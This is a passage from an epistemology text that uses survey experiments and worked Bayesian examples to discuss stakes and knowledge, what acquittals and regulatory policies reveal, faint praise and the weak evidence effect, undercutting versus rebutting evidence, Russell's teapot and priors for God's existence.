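Philosophers assumed that most people would react to the bank cases as they did. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested this with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, using 14 languages. Each person read a story in which either little or a lot depended on making the deposit. In both stories, the husband, Bob, says he knows the bank will be open, and it will be. The analysis included the 3,530 people who correctly answered a question about how important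 the deposit was. Bob's statement was judged true by 85% of those who read the low-stakes story and 82% of those who read the high-stakes one. Some people might have been taking Bob's point of view, so the researchers also asked whether he knew or only thought he knew. Fewer people said that he knew, but the gap was still small, with 63% saying so for the low-stakes story and 58% for the high-stakes one.

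Defenders of a stakes effect have several replies. DeRose suggests that when Bob says "I know", listeners lower their standards to make his statement true, which could cancel out the effect of higher stakes. Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, argues that ordinary readers notice the stakes but don't work out what follows from them. Pinillos added a passage to each story saying whether the stakes made it appropriate for the couple to assume that the bank would be open. Among the 89 people who passed the comprehension checks, 35 of 49 said that Bob knew when the assumption was appropriate, and only 5 of 40 when it wasn't. The difference is large, but the added passage may have caused too much of it, because telling readers that Bob's evidence doesn't entitle him to assume something strongly hints that he doesn't know it.

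Asking how much evidence someone would need in order to know something gives different results from asking whether they know it. In an earlier experiment by Pinillos, people said a student would have to proofread a paper about twice to know it had no typos if little depended on it, but five times if a lot did. Rose and colleagues point out that other researchers got the same pattern after replacing "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", so the pattern may have nothing to do with knowledge. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues asked both kinds of question in 17 populations. The stakes mattered when people said how much evidence someone needed, but not when they judged whether someone with fixed evidence knew.

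*The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) found a larger effect. It asked people to imagine saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and then receiving a phone call. When the call was about an unrelated family matter, 7% withdrew the claim, compared with 53% when they learned that missing the deposit would be a disaster. In another version, people imagined saying that their colleague Peter knew, and then learning that they themselves had a lot at stake. In that case 61% withdrew the claim, compared with 11% after an unrelated call. Stanley's view has trouble explaining this result, because nothing had changed for Peter. Contextualism can explain it more easily, since the stakes had risen for the person using the word "know".

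Shurakov's results are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that stakes never affect how people talk about knowledge. But standing by a claim that other people will rely on is also an action, and it becomes riskier as the stakes rise. Some of the people who withdrew the claim may have been refusing to vouch for the bank's hours, rather than judging that they hadn't known them. Together, the experiments give pragmatic encroachment much less support than philosophers once expected, though Fantl and McGrath's argument doesn't rely on surveys.

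### What an acquittal records

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence doesn't have to prove innocence. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should acquit unless they are at least 10/11, or about 91%, confident of guilt. Courts set a high standard but don't define reasonable doubt as a number.

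Jurors who think a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should therefore acquit, because 80% isn't enough to convict. They don't have to believe the defendant is innocent, since an acquittal means only that the prosecution didn't prove its case.

An acquittal can still be evidence of innocence for someone who didn't see the trial. Suppose juries acquit 90% of innocent defendants and 30% of guilty ones. An acquittal then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for guilt. An outsider who was 80% confident of the defendant's guilt should drop to about 57% after hearing the verdict, which still makes guilt more likely than not.

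Scottish juries could once return a verdict of "not proven" as well as "guilty" or "not guilty". It was an acquittal, with the same legal effect as "not guilty", but it seemed to separate defendants whom the jury merely couldn't convict from those it thought innocent. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) notes that no statute ever defined it, and nobody could be sure what a jury meant by choosing it. The justice secretary, Angela Constance, said that it denied complainers closure and could leave the accused with a lingering stigma. A jury that chose "not proven" over "not guilty" seemed to be hinting that it suspected the accused.

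Scotland abolished the not proven verdict in new trials from 1 January 2026. The act abolishing it passed by 71 votes to 46, according to the STV News report *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials*. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) says the change doesn't apply to jury trials that had reached the reading of the indictment before that date. The society still had significant concerns about removing the verdict. According to the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026), other parts of the act were not yet in force in June 2026, and it was too early to assess the effects of the reforms.

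The act also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of the fifteen jurors to ten. A defendant can now be acquitted even if nine jurors are convinced of guilt. The verdict is "not guilty" both in that case and when all fifteen jurors think the defendant innocent, so the public can learn little from the verdict alone about what the jury believed.

### Shown dangerous or shown safe

Regulators face a similar problem when they have to decide about a product before the evidence shows whether it is safe. Suppose two regulators have the same evidence about a new food additive, and both have a credence of 0.30 that it is dangerous. Under the illustrative thresholds, tests would show the additive to be dangerous if they raised this credence to 0.95, and safe if they lowered it to 0.05, so both regulators suspend judgment. If one allows additives unless they have been shown to be dangerous,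 it will allow this one, while a regulator that allows only additives shown to be safe will ban it.

The two policies lead to opposite decisions at every credence between 0.05 and 0.95. In terms of $L$ and $M$, allowing the additive unless someone shows it to be dangerous makes sense if banning a safe additive is 19 times as bad as allowing a dangerous one. Requiring proof of safety makes sense if allowing a dangerous additive is 19 times as bad as banning a safe one, which is the more plausible ratio for an additive that only makes sweets brighter. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 0.50, and a regulator that demanded proof of safety would ban many additives that it should allow.

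The choice of policy also affects who looks for evidence. A manufacturer that has to show its additive is safe has a reason to pay for tests. When the regulator has to show that the additive is dangerous, the manufacturer may be better off if nobody tests it.

Someone who learns only that a regulator banned an additive can't tell whether tests found a danger or nobody ran any. Likewise, a developer's safeguards on an AI model aren't proof that it believes the model is dangerous, because it may have added them as a precaution.

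## When weak evidence for a claim counts against it

The unsigned note slightly raised the manager's credence that Ruth took the money, as any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 should. But people often become less convinced of a claim after hearing a weak argument for it. Suppose James has applied to study mathematics at university, and his maths teacher writes in his reference only that he is punctual. Most readers will then think less of James as a mathematician, even though punctuality is not a bad sign in a student.

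In an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?*, one bag holds 55 caramels and 45 green candies, and another holds 45 caramels and 55 red ones. Someone picks a bag without knowing which it is, takes out a candy at random and gets a caramel. The likelihood ratio for the bag with green candies is 55/45, or about 1.2, so their credence that they picked that bag should rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

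But suppose that instead of drawing at random, they let a friend look inside. The friend wants to convince them that it is the green bag, but holds up a caramel. A green candy would have settled the matter. If the friend would show a green candy nine times in ten when the bag contains any, and always a caramel when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the credence that it is the green bag falls to 0.09.

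The caramel is the same in both cases, but the second person has also learned that a friend who had every reason to show a green candy didn't show one. Positive evidence still can't lower a rational credence, as long as the likelihood ratio is based on everything the person has learned, including what the source left out. The ratio of 1.5 for the note about Ruth already reflected the missing details, because it was the ratio for a note without any.

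### What the teacher leaves out

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, explain the reference for James in the same way. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should be as informative as the situation requires. The teacher must know whether James is good at maths, and a reference for a maths course ought to mention it. Readers therefore suspect the teacher has an opinion but would rather not write it down.

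In their model, a source can do three things with a claim $h$, here the claim that James is good at maths. The source can affirm it, deny it or say nothing about it. If $n$ stands for saying nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is false after a silence:

$$P(\neg h \mid n) = \frac{P(\neg h)\,P(n \mid \neg h)}{P(n)}$$

This is higher than the prior probability that the claim is false whenever $P(n \mid h)$ is smaller than $P(n \mid \neg h)$, that is, when the source is less likely to stay silent if the claim is true than if it is false. This should hold for sources who know the answer, like to give good news and don't lie. Sources who know nothing about James's maths will be silent either way, so their silence is uninformative. If a source prefers to pass on bad news, silence is evidence that the claim is true.

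The table applies this, with invented figures, to three people who might write to the university. The reader starts with a credence of 0.60 that James is good at maths, and the remark about punctuality has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 on its own.

| Who writes | Chance of not mentioning maths if James is good at it | Chance if he isn't | Credence after the silence | Credence after the silence and the remark |
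|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maths teacher who likes him | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A tutor who barely knows him | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| A teacher who mentions maths mainly to complain | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

In every row, the remark about punctuality slightly strengthens the case for James. In the first row, the silence about his maths weakens it far more. A reader can't avoid this by ignoring omissions, because anyone who thought the friendly teacher was likely to praise James's maths, and would have become more confident on reading that praise, has to become less confident when it is missing.

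A railway timetable is an extreme case because it lists every stop, so passengers who don't find Oxford on it can be confident that the train won't stop there. Harris and colleagues call this completeness "epistemic closure", which is unrelated to the closure principles about combining beliefs. They treat it as a matter of degree and apply the same reasoning to a person's own unsuccessful search for a lost sock.

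The reader also has to guess what the writer could have said instead. Linguists study a simpler version of this problem, in which a weak word leads listeners to reject a stronger one. "The movie was good" suggests that it wasn't amazing, but not that it wasn't funny. As *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) points out, the speaker never utters the alternatives, so listeners can't be sure which ones to reject. The reference for James is easier to interpret because everyone knows what a maths department wants to hear about, though it isn't evidence for or against unrelated abilities such as singing.

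### Testing the effect of faint praise

To test their model, Harris and colleagues gave 95 Cardiff undergraduates a university application from a fictional student called James. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place to study maths, then read a reference and rated him again. One group read a reference from a teacher who had taught James maths throughout his A-level course and wrote only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". A second group read the same words from a personal tutor who met him once a term. The third group read a reference in which the maths teacher first praised James's ability to analyse proofs and pick up new material, then added the remark about punctuality.

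The teacher's faint praise lowered the average rating, which started at 58. The same words from the tutor had no reliable effect. In the third group, the average was 77.5 after the strong praise, and the remark about punctuality raised it further. One student explained a lower rating by saying the teacher had "left out lots of information about his ability".

The contrast between the two groups who heard from the teacher is convincing, because the same sentence lowered the ratings in one and raised them in the other. The contrast between the teacher and the tutor is less convincing, because it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly failed the more common two-sided test. The finding of "no reliable effect" for the tutor's remark also doesn't show that the remark did nothing, because 31 students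 are too few to establish that.

The students also estimated how likely the source was to leave out James's mathematical ability if he had it and if he didn't. Of the 62 who read only faint praise and answered these questions, 58 gave answers that met the condition for silence to count against him. None of the other four lowered their ratings, which fits the model, but four is a very small number. The 62 also include the tutor's group, so at least 26 people in that group gave answers that should have produced some drop. Perhaps the drop was too small to notice. The model predicts individual ratings better. They correlated at 0.43 with the ratings calculated from each student's own estimates, and Harris and colleagues didn't adjust the model to fit them.

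The journal version, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), presents the model as a general account of when faint praise should backfire. It treats faint praise as an argument from ignorance, which draws a conclusion from missing evidence. The missing evidence is informative here because the teacher had the knowledge and the motive to provide it, although logic textbooks often list such arguments as fallacies.

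The rise after strong praise is also evidence against a rival theory that people average the arguments they hear. If they did, a remark about punctuality should have diluted the praise for James's maths. Other experiments have found dilution. In one from *The paradox of argument strength*, people who read a strong argument for building a railway gave the project an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.47 for people who also read three weak arguments. But another experiment in the same series found that weak arguments added to the effect of a strong one. Missing evidence doesn't easily explain the railway result, since both groups read the strong argument.

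Giving too many reasons can also make people suspicious. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues had 60 people read text messages in which someone mentions an everyday action, such as ordering a takeaway, with or without four good reasons for it. When the messages included reasons, participants inferred that the sender had expected disapproval, but they didn't think the recipient would end up thinking less of the action. People can apparently learn something from a speaker's decision to argue at all, even if it isn't enough to outweigh the arguments.

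### Weak evidence from a questionnaire

The writer of a reference letter chooses what to put in it. But Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists then at Brown University, found a similar drop in 2011 when the evidence came from a questionnaire. They called it the *weak evidence effect*.

*The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes one experiment in which 98 people judged how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives, about a month before the 2010 American midterm elections. Some read only that the elections were coming up. The others also read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race there. NHPR reports that those who knew about the endorsement rated a Republican win at 56.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.8 for those who didn't. A separate group had agreed that the endorsement was evidence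 for a Republican win.

The participants then chose between \$10 for certain and \$30 if the Republicans won the House. Those who had read about the endorsement were less likely to take the gamble, even though it was the better choice at the average rating of either group. The gamble is worth more than \$10 on average to anyone whose credence in a Republican win is above one third.

The effect appeared with other topics. Brown University's announcement of the research describes a question about whether a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some people were told that the Senate had passed a \$250 tax credit for buying a hybrid. In another question, people were asked to bet on whether milk would spoil by a certain date, and some were told that the fridge had lost power for 30 minutes. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) reprints an item in which people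 judged whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years, and some first read that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops. Each time, people given the weak evidence thought the outcome less likely or were less willing to bet on it.

Fernbach and his co-authors think this is a mistake. They argue that people who read about a cause imagine how it would bring about the outcome, find it too weak, and forget the other possible causes. People who read about no cause think of their own reasons, which are usually better. In the election example, someone who hears about one newspaper in Colorado may stop thinking about the economy or the national polls.

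The participants may instead have drawn a conclusion from what the questionnaire left out. If a newspaper endorsement was the best news it contained for the Republicans, perhaps they weren't doing well. Readers made this objection in an online discussion, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, and one added that a \$250 credit is a sign of token support in Congress. According to the original paper's abstract, which the discussion quotes, the second experiment ruled out this explanation.

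The objection about the tax credit is good, but it applies only to that question. The size of the credit shows how little the Senate was willing to do, which would be discouraging no matter who mentioned it. The endorsement has no similar implication. A brief power cut also can't make milk less likely to spoil, so participants had reason to think spoilage less likely only if they assumed that the questionnaire would have mentioned anything worse.

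It is harder to be sure that none of them made such an assumption. The people who rated the evidence as supportive considered it on its own, but people who see it just before a question may wonder why it is there. So the effect shows that weak evidence can lower confidence even when its source isn't openly arguing for anything, but it is less clear that everyone whose confidence fell made an error. There may also be other explanations. Bhui and Gershman's *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* shows that people's beliefs about causes can reverse the effect of a message. One of its experiments used the car rental company Avis's slogan "We're No. 2—that means we try harder", which gives customers a reason to choose Avis but also tells them that a competitor is ahead.

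### The Stick Contest

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, ran a better test of the explanation from silence. They varied how strong the evidence was and found out what people expected from the person presenting it. They used a game called the Stick Contest, in which a judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks is more or less than 5 inches. Each stick is between 1 and 9 inches long. Two contestants can see all five, and each shows the judge one. The judge knows that one contestant wins money if the judge decides that the average is longer than 5 inches, and the other wins money if the judge decides that it is shorter.

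The 723 participants first looked at an example set, with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which stick each contestant would show. Then they acted as the judge for a new set. In the example, 67% had expected contestants to start with their strongest evidence, such as the 9-inch stick for the contestant arguing for "longer". When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from that contestant, they counted it against the contestant's side. Their average rating was 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant's side. Among the other participants, the average was 50.1, so on average the weak evidence didn't sway them either way. An earlier round with 708 participants had a similar result.

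Barnett and colleagues explain this with a model of how the contestant chooses. For the contestant arguing for "longer", the chance of showing a particular stick $u$ is

$$P(\text{show } u) \propto P(\text{longer} \mid u)^{\beta}$$

Here $P(\text{longer} \mid u)$ is the credence the stick would produce in a judge who took it at face value, and $\beta$ measures how hard the contestant is trying to persuade. If $\beta$ is 0, the contestant picks a stick at random. As $\beta$ grows, the contestant becomes more likely to show the longest stick. A judge who expects this can infer from a 6-inch stick that there probably aren't any longer ones.

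The model fitted the ratings best on the assumption that participants who expected the strongest evidence reasoned this way and the others mostly took the stick at face value. In its main rival, which Craig McKenzie and colleagues proposed in 2002, people hold an argument to a minimum standard and count it against the side it supports if it falls short. The rival fitted only slightly worse, but it doesn't explain the most striking result, which is that the people whose confidence fell were the ones who had expected the strongest stick.

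The experiment measured these expectations without changing them, so it can't show that they caused the drop. People who expected weaker sticks might have differed in some other way, such as paying less attention. But Barnett and colleagues found that the two groups did about equally well on checks for consistent answers. All the participants also predicted the contestants' choices before they became judges, which may have made them think harder about strategy than jurors or newspaper readers normally do. A study that trained some people to expect strong evidence first and others to expect weak evidence would be more conclusive.

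These results don't show that Fernbach and his co-authors were wrong about the midterm elections. The contestants were paid to persuade the judge, whereas the questionnaire wasn't written to help the Republicans. Barnett and colleagues accept that several mechanisms could produce a weak evidence effect. A judge who lowers their credence because a contestant had a motive to show stronger evidence is reasoning well, but a voter who lowers theirs because one newspaper made them forget the other evidence is not, even if both give the same rating.

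### How far the credence should fall

In all these experiments, people given weak evidence were still far from disbelieving the claim. The teacher's faint praise lowered James's rating by less than 8 points, so the average student still thought he should probably get a place. People who read about the endorsement still thought a Republican win more likely than not. Even the rating of 34.7 in the Stick Contest shows only doubt that the contestant's side was right.

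Some of the judges in the Stick Contest perhaps should have gone further. Suppose the sticks came in whole-inch lengths, all equally likely. If a judge knew that a 6-inch stick was the longest of the five, there would be only about a 3% chance that the average was above 5 inches. If no two sticks could be the same length, the average couldn't be more than 4 inches. The judges couldn't be certain that the contestant had shown the longest stick, but people do tend to be too trusting about omissions in other settings. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players mostly revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

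Still, silence justifies disbelief only if the source would very probably have spoken had the claim been true. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.50 needs a likelihood ratio of 1/19 to reach 0.05. Even if the source is certain to stay silent when the claim is false, it must be at most about 5% likely to stay silent when the claim is true. A complete railway timetable meets this standard, but few reference letters do. The teacher may have been in a hurry, or may have assumed that James's grades would show his ability in maths. In the table, the friendly teacher's letter lowers the reader's credence from 0.60 to 0.34, which is enough to doubt that James is good at maths but not to disbelieve it.

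A lack of stronger evidence can matter more when the claim was already improbable. Suppose the manager, whose credence in Ruth's guilt is 0.14 after reading the note, hires an investigator to build a case against her. The investigator watches the camera footage and interviews the staff, then reports only that Ruth seemed distracted that day. Suppose her distraction has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 by itself, and the chance that the investigator would have nothing better to report is 95% if Ruth is innocent and 40% if she is guilty. The combined ratio is then about 0.5, and the manager's credence falls to 0.08.

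If the investigator were more thorough, with only a 25% chance of coming up with nothing better on a guilty person, the credence would fall to 0.05, low enough for disbelief on the illustrative threshold. As in the office with fifty keyholders, though, the credence would be low mainly because of the number of keys. The manager would also need to know roughly how good the investigator is at finding evidence and how willing to report it, and nobody knows either about whoever wrote the note.

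## What follows when the evidence for a claim is discredited

Suppose the manager does find out who wrote the note about Ruth. It was a temp with no key, who had seen nothing and picked her name at random from the list of keyholders. This discredits the only evidence against Ruth, but it doesn't clear her. The temp was as likely to pick her name if she took the money as if she didn't, so the note has a likelihood ratio of 1. The manager's credence that she took the money falls from 0.14 to 0.10, where it was before anyone accused her.

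### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

Finding out about the temp is like finding out that red lights are shining on the widgets. Learning about the lights removes a reason to think the widgets are red, but it doesn't show that they are another colour. Both discoveries are *undercutting* evidence, which is evidence that a source or argument doesn't support its conclusion. The door records placing Ruth outside the building are *rebutting* evidence, which is evidence that the conclusion is false.

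The distinction and the widget example come from John Pollock. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he gives a version with people as the sources. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but it isn't a reason to think all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can still be right by accident.

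Pollock adds that rebutting, unlike undercutting, is symmetrical. If a hundred white swans count against what Herbert says, then what Herbert says counts against the conclusion that all swans are white. But nothing Herbert says about swans is a reason to distrust Simon. Undercutting evidence can also be undercut. If Simon turned out to be a jealous rival who calls every ornithologist incompetent, Herbert's word would count again.

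### Three witnesses

Suppose again that the money went missing on either Thursday or Friday, and that the manager gives each day a credence of 0.50. A witness says it was Friday. The manager thinks this witness names the right day four times in five, whichever day it was, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the manager's credence in Friday rises to 0.80.

If the witness answered by tossing a coin, they were equally likely to say "Friday" whether or not that was true. The ratio is therefore 1, and the manager's credence falls from 0.80 back to 0.50. The manager has only taken back an increase that was never justified, and has learned nothing about Thursday.

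The credence should fall below 0.50 only if the witness is wrong more often than chance. A witness who says the opposite of the truth four times in five has a ratio of 1/4, and hearing "Friday" from this witness should lower the credence to 0.20. The table also shows cases where the manager had other information at the start. The initial credence in Friday might have been 0.01 because the office was closed that day, or 0.90 because somebody hastily counted the cash on Thursday night.

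| Witness who says "Friday" | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times in five | 4 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Tossed a coin | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Wrong four times in five | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.69 |

Few real witnesses are wrong so often that their testimony supports the opposite claim. To be wrong that regularly, a person has to know the answer and hide it, or keep making the same mistake. Someone who would have said "Friday" whatever happened, perhaps to get a Friday worker into trouble, is dishonest, but their testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the manager should ignore it rather than believe the opposite.

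A witness who is usually wrong can still be right more often than chance, and their testimony then supports what they say. Suppose a witness has to say which of the ten keyholders took the money, and such witnesses are wrong 80% of the time. They are right one time in five, while a random guess would be right one time in ten. If the witness names Ruth, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the innocent keyholders, the credence in her guilt should rise from 0.10 to 0.20.

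Evidence can also be partly discredited. If the manager thinks there is an even chance that the witness tossed a coin, the witness's answer has a 65% chance of being right, so the manager's credence in Friday should be 0.65.

Rebutting evidence can leave a credence at the same value as undercutting evidence does. Pollock describes two reliable people who come into a windowless room, one saying that it is raining and the other that it isn't. If both are as reliable as the earlier witness, their ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel out and the credence in rain stays at 0.50. A third equally reliable person who denied the rain would lower it to 0.20, but further proof that the earlier witness tossed a coin could not lower the credence in Friday below its starting point.

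However, the way a piece of evidence fails is sometimes informative. If an investigator with access to every camera in the building forges a photograph of Ruth at the cash box, the manager may reasonably suspect that the real footage showed nothing. The forgery is then new evidence about Ruth, because the investigator could have found real footage of her if it existed. A forgery by a stranger with no access to the cameras wouldn't support the same suspicion.

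### Bad arguments for true conclusions

A bad argument for a claim, like a discredited witness, doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose a colleague says that Ruth must be innocent because she keeps a dog, and dog owners are honest. The argument is bad, but it doesn't follow that Ruth is guilty. Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad is a fallacy known as the *argument from fallacy*.

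A bad argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, because anyone can make up a bad argument for anything. Another colleague could argue that Ruth must be guilty because she was born in March. If a bad argument showed its conclusion to be false, the two colleagues' arguments would together show that Ruth is neither innocent nor guilty.

The inference often goes unnoticed because its conclusion is often true. A person who finds the mistake in a design for a perpetual motion machine will correctly say that the machine doesn't work, but they had excellent reasons to think so before they looked at the design. If a claim has a prior of 0.01, a worthless argument leaves its probability at 0.01, as the coin-tossing witness does in the table. That is below the illustrative threshold of 0.05 for disbelief, and it is easy to attribute the disbelief to the argument's failure rather than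 to the low prior.

### Russell's teapot

Russell's *Is There a God?* (1952) gives the best-known example of a claim that people disbelieve without having looked for evidence. Suppose someone claims that a china teapot is orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, and that it is too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell says it would be nonsense to conclude that nobody may doubt it.

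Russell was answering people who thought it was up to sceptics to disprove religious doctrines. He concluded that there is no reason to believe those doctrines, which is weaker than saying they are false. In the same article he said there is no evidence that the universe has a purpose, but declined to assert that it has none. Russell (1956) similarly said in a letter that he couldn't prove that the gods of Olympus or the Christian God don't exist, but that there is no positive evidence that they do.

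Later atheists have taken Russell's teapot argument further, saying that because nobody is agnostic about the teapot, people should disbelieve in God too in the absence of evidence. Sharlow, in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, objects that people disbelieve in the teapot because it is improbable, not because it is unproven. A china teapot could get into such an orbit only if somebody put it there or some freak event threw it off the Earth, and as far as anyone knows neither has happened. The argument would have failed if Russell had chosen an oblong rock with two craters. Nobody may have observed that rock either, but space contains so many rocks that it would be surprising if none fitted the description. Sharlow makes the same point with an undiscovered sparrow-sized bird in the Amazon jungle. Most people would sensibly keep an open mind about whether such a bird exists.

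Sharlow seems right about this. He also calls the argument circular, since it makes God look improbable only to people who already think God is as improbable as a teapot. That is a fair objection to the later atheists' use of the teapot, but not to Russell's. Russell needed only one example of a claim that nobody can disprove but that is still not worth believing.

Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, finds another difference between denying the teapot and denying God. People who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the universe. An atheist also has to hold that the universe exists, and is the way it is, for some reason other than God. So a person can't estimate a prior for God by asking how odd one more object in the solar system would be, though this difference doesn't make God probable.

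### Atheism, agnosticism and low priors

If the teapot analogy can't settle whether poor evidence for God supports atheism or agnosticism, we need other arguments. Paul Draper examines the main ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017). He defines atheism as the claim that God doesn't exist, so an atheist in this sense believes that God doesn't exist rather than merely lacking a belief in God.

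Draper starts with what Gary Gutting calls the "no arguments argument", which is that there are no good reasons to believe that God exists, and that this is itself a good reason to believe that God doesn't. This fails as a general rule, because having no good reason to believe that a coin will land heads is no reason to believe it won't. It also fails for claims that something exists, because there could easily be intelligent life in distant galaxies without anyone on Earth having evidence of it. The rule is plausible if it covers only things that would probably have left evidence, but then the argument needs a premise about what God would be likely to reveal.

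Draper thinks a different argument is more promising. It starts from the assumption, granted for the sake of argument, that the evidence about God is ambiguous or absent. If so, there is no reason to change one's initial credence that God exists, which according to the argument should be very low.

To support this, Draper compares two broad views about where minds come from, which he calls *source physicalism* and *source idealism*. Source physicalism is the view that the physical world came first and produced everything mental. Source idealism is the view that the mental came first and produced everything physical. The two views are symmetrical and about equally specific, so it is reasonable to treat them as equally probable before looking at any evidence. Traditional belief in God is a very specific form of source idealism. It requires a single mind that is all-powerful, all-knowing, eternal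 and morally perfect, and it is false if any of these details is wrong. It therefore starts out many times less probable than source idealism, and so many times less probable than source physicalism.

Draper doesn't say how many times. If the number is $k$, and the evidence doesn't favour God over source physicalism, the probability that God exists can be at most

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

because the two hypotheses can't both be true and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For disbelief at 0.05, $k$ has to be at least 19. If it is only 4, the limit is 0.20, which is enough for doubt but not for disbelief.

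The argument also requires that the evidence not favour God's existence, and theists will deny that. Draper replies that they tend to describe the evidence too generally. Consciousness may be more likely to exist if God does. But neuroscience has also found that conscious states depend very heavily on the brain. Source physicalism would lead people to expect this dependence, whereas a God with no body could have made minds that didn't need bodies.

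Draper's separate argument from good and evil is closer to rebutting evidence. He imagines a creator just like God except that it cares more about an interesting story than about anyone's welfare. He argues that this creator starts out no less probable than God and that the world's mixture of happiness and suffering fits it far better. Anyone persuaded by this has evidence against God in particular and doesn't have to assume that God was improbable from the start.

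### How people can disagree about a prior

The priors in the office came from counting keys, and the low prior for the teapot comes from knowing how crockery moves from place to place. Neither method can give a prior for God's existence, so Draper relies on specificity and symmetry instead. More specific claims have more ways to be false, and claims that mirror each other should have equal priors.

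Specificity, the less controversial of the two, also explains why Sharlow's "oblong rock with two craters" is easy to believe in, since many rocks would fit that description. A rock measuring exactly 31 centimetres, at an exact point in space at noon today, would be about as hard to believe in as the teapot.

But we can't always set a claim's prior by how specific it is. Robin Le Poidevin, whose case for agnosticism Draper discusses, defines God more loosely, as the intentional cause of the universe and the ultimate source of love and moral knowledge. Le Poidevin argues that nobody can show whether this claim is more or less specific than its denial, so there is no firm basis for giving it a low prior or a high one. Both could be right, since Draper's argument is about a more detailed God. Some people may also think simplicity matters. Theists such as Richard Swinburne regard God as a simple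 explanation of a complex universe, and someone who thinks simple hypotheses start out more probable could reject Draper's low prior without making a mathematical mistake.

People propose very different priors for God's existence. According to the blog post *A Default Argument for Atheism* (2009), the philosopher Michael Tooley sets the prior at 1/3 and concludes that atheism is the default position. His figure is the prior that an all-powerful and all-knowing being is also morally good, presumably because it might instead be evil or indifferent. But on the illustrative thresholds, 1/3 is well inside the range for suspending judgment, so without further evidence Tooley's prior supports only a lean towards atheism. In *The Probability of God*, Huemer (2025) discusses a debate in which one speaker, Matthew Adelstein, suggested that the prior was not too low and that the evidence left God more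 probable than not. Huemer thinks both the prior and the probability given the evidence are lower, but he gives no number and wonders to what extent he has a prior at all.

Such differences can remain even when people agree about the evidence. Suppose two people agree that all the evidence together has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of God's existence. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/3 ends at 0.83, and someone who starts at 1/1,000 ends at about 0.01. The second person disbelieves in God even though they think the evidence as a whole supports God's existence. This is no stranger than disbelieving a single accusation against one of fifty keyholders if they have a good reason for starting at 1/1,000, but otherwise their disbelief rests on a number they made up.

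Even a well-founded low probability won't persuade everyone to disbelieve a claim. Draper notes that moving from "very probably false" to "reasonable to disbelieve" relies on something like a threshold for belief, and that some philosophers reject this step because of the lottery paradox. They could accept all of his calculations and still remain agnostic about the claim.

### Belief pills and the evolution of morality

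People can also discredit a belief of their own by finding out where it came from. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes Joyce as saying that someone who discovers they were slipped the pill should lose faith in the belief, although the discovery doesn't show that it is false. Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, so anyone who reacted by concluding that he won would replace a true belief with a false one. The discovery is undercutting evidence, because the pill would have produced the same belief whoever won. Someone with no other evidence should become agnostic, but someone who has also read about the battle in a history book can keep the belief on that basis.

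Joyce thinks human moral beliefs have a similar origin. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, sets out his account. Natural selection favoured people who helped their relatives, and later people who helped others who would return the favour. A stronger desire or a bad mood can override a desire to help, so people who believed that they *had* to help would have been more dependable. Our ancestors would therefore have benefited from believing in moral obligations whether or not there were any.

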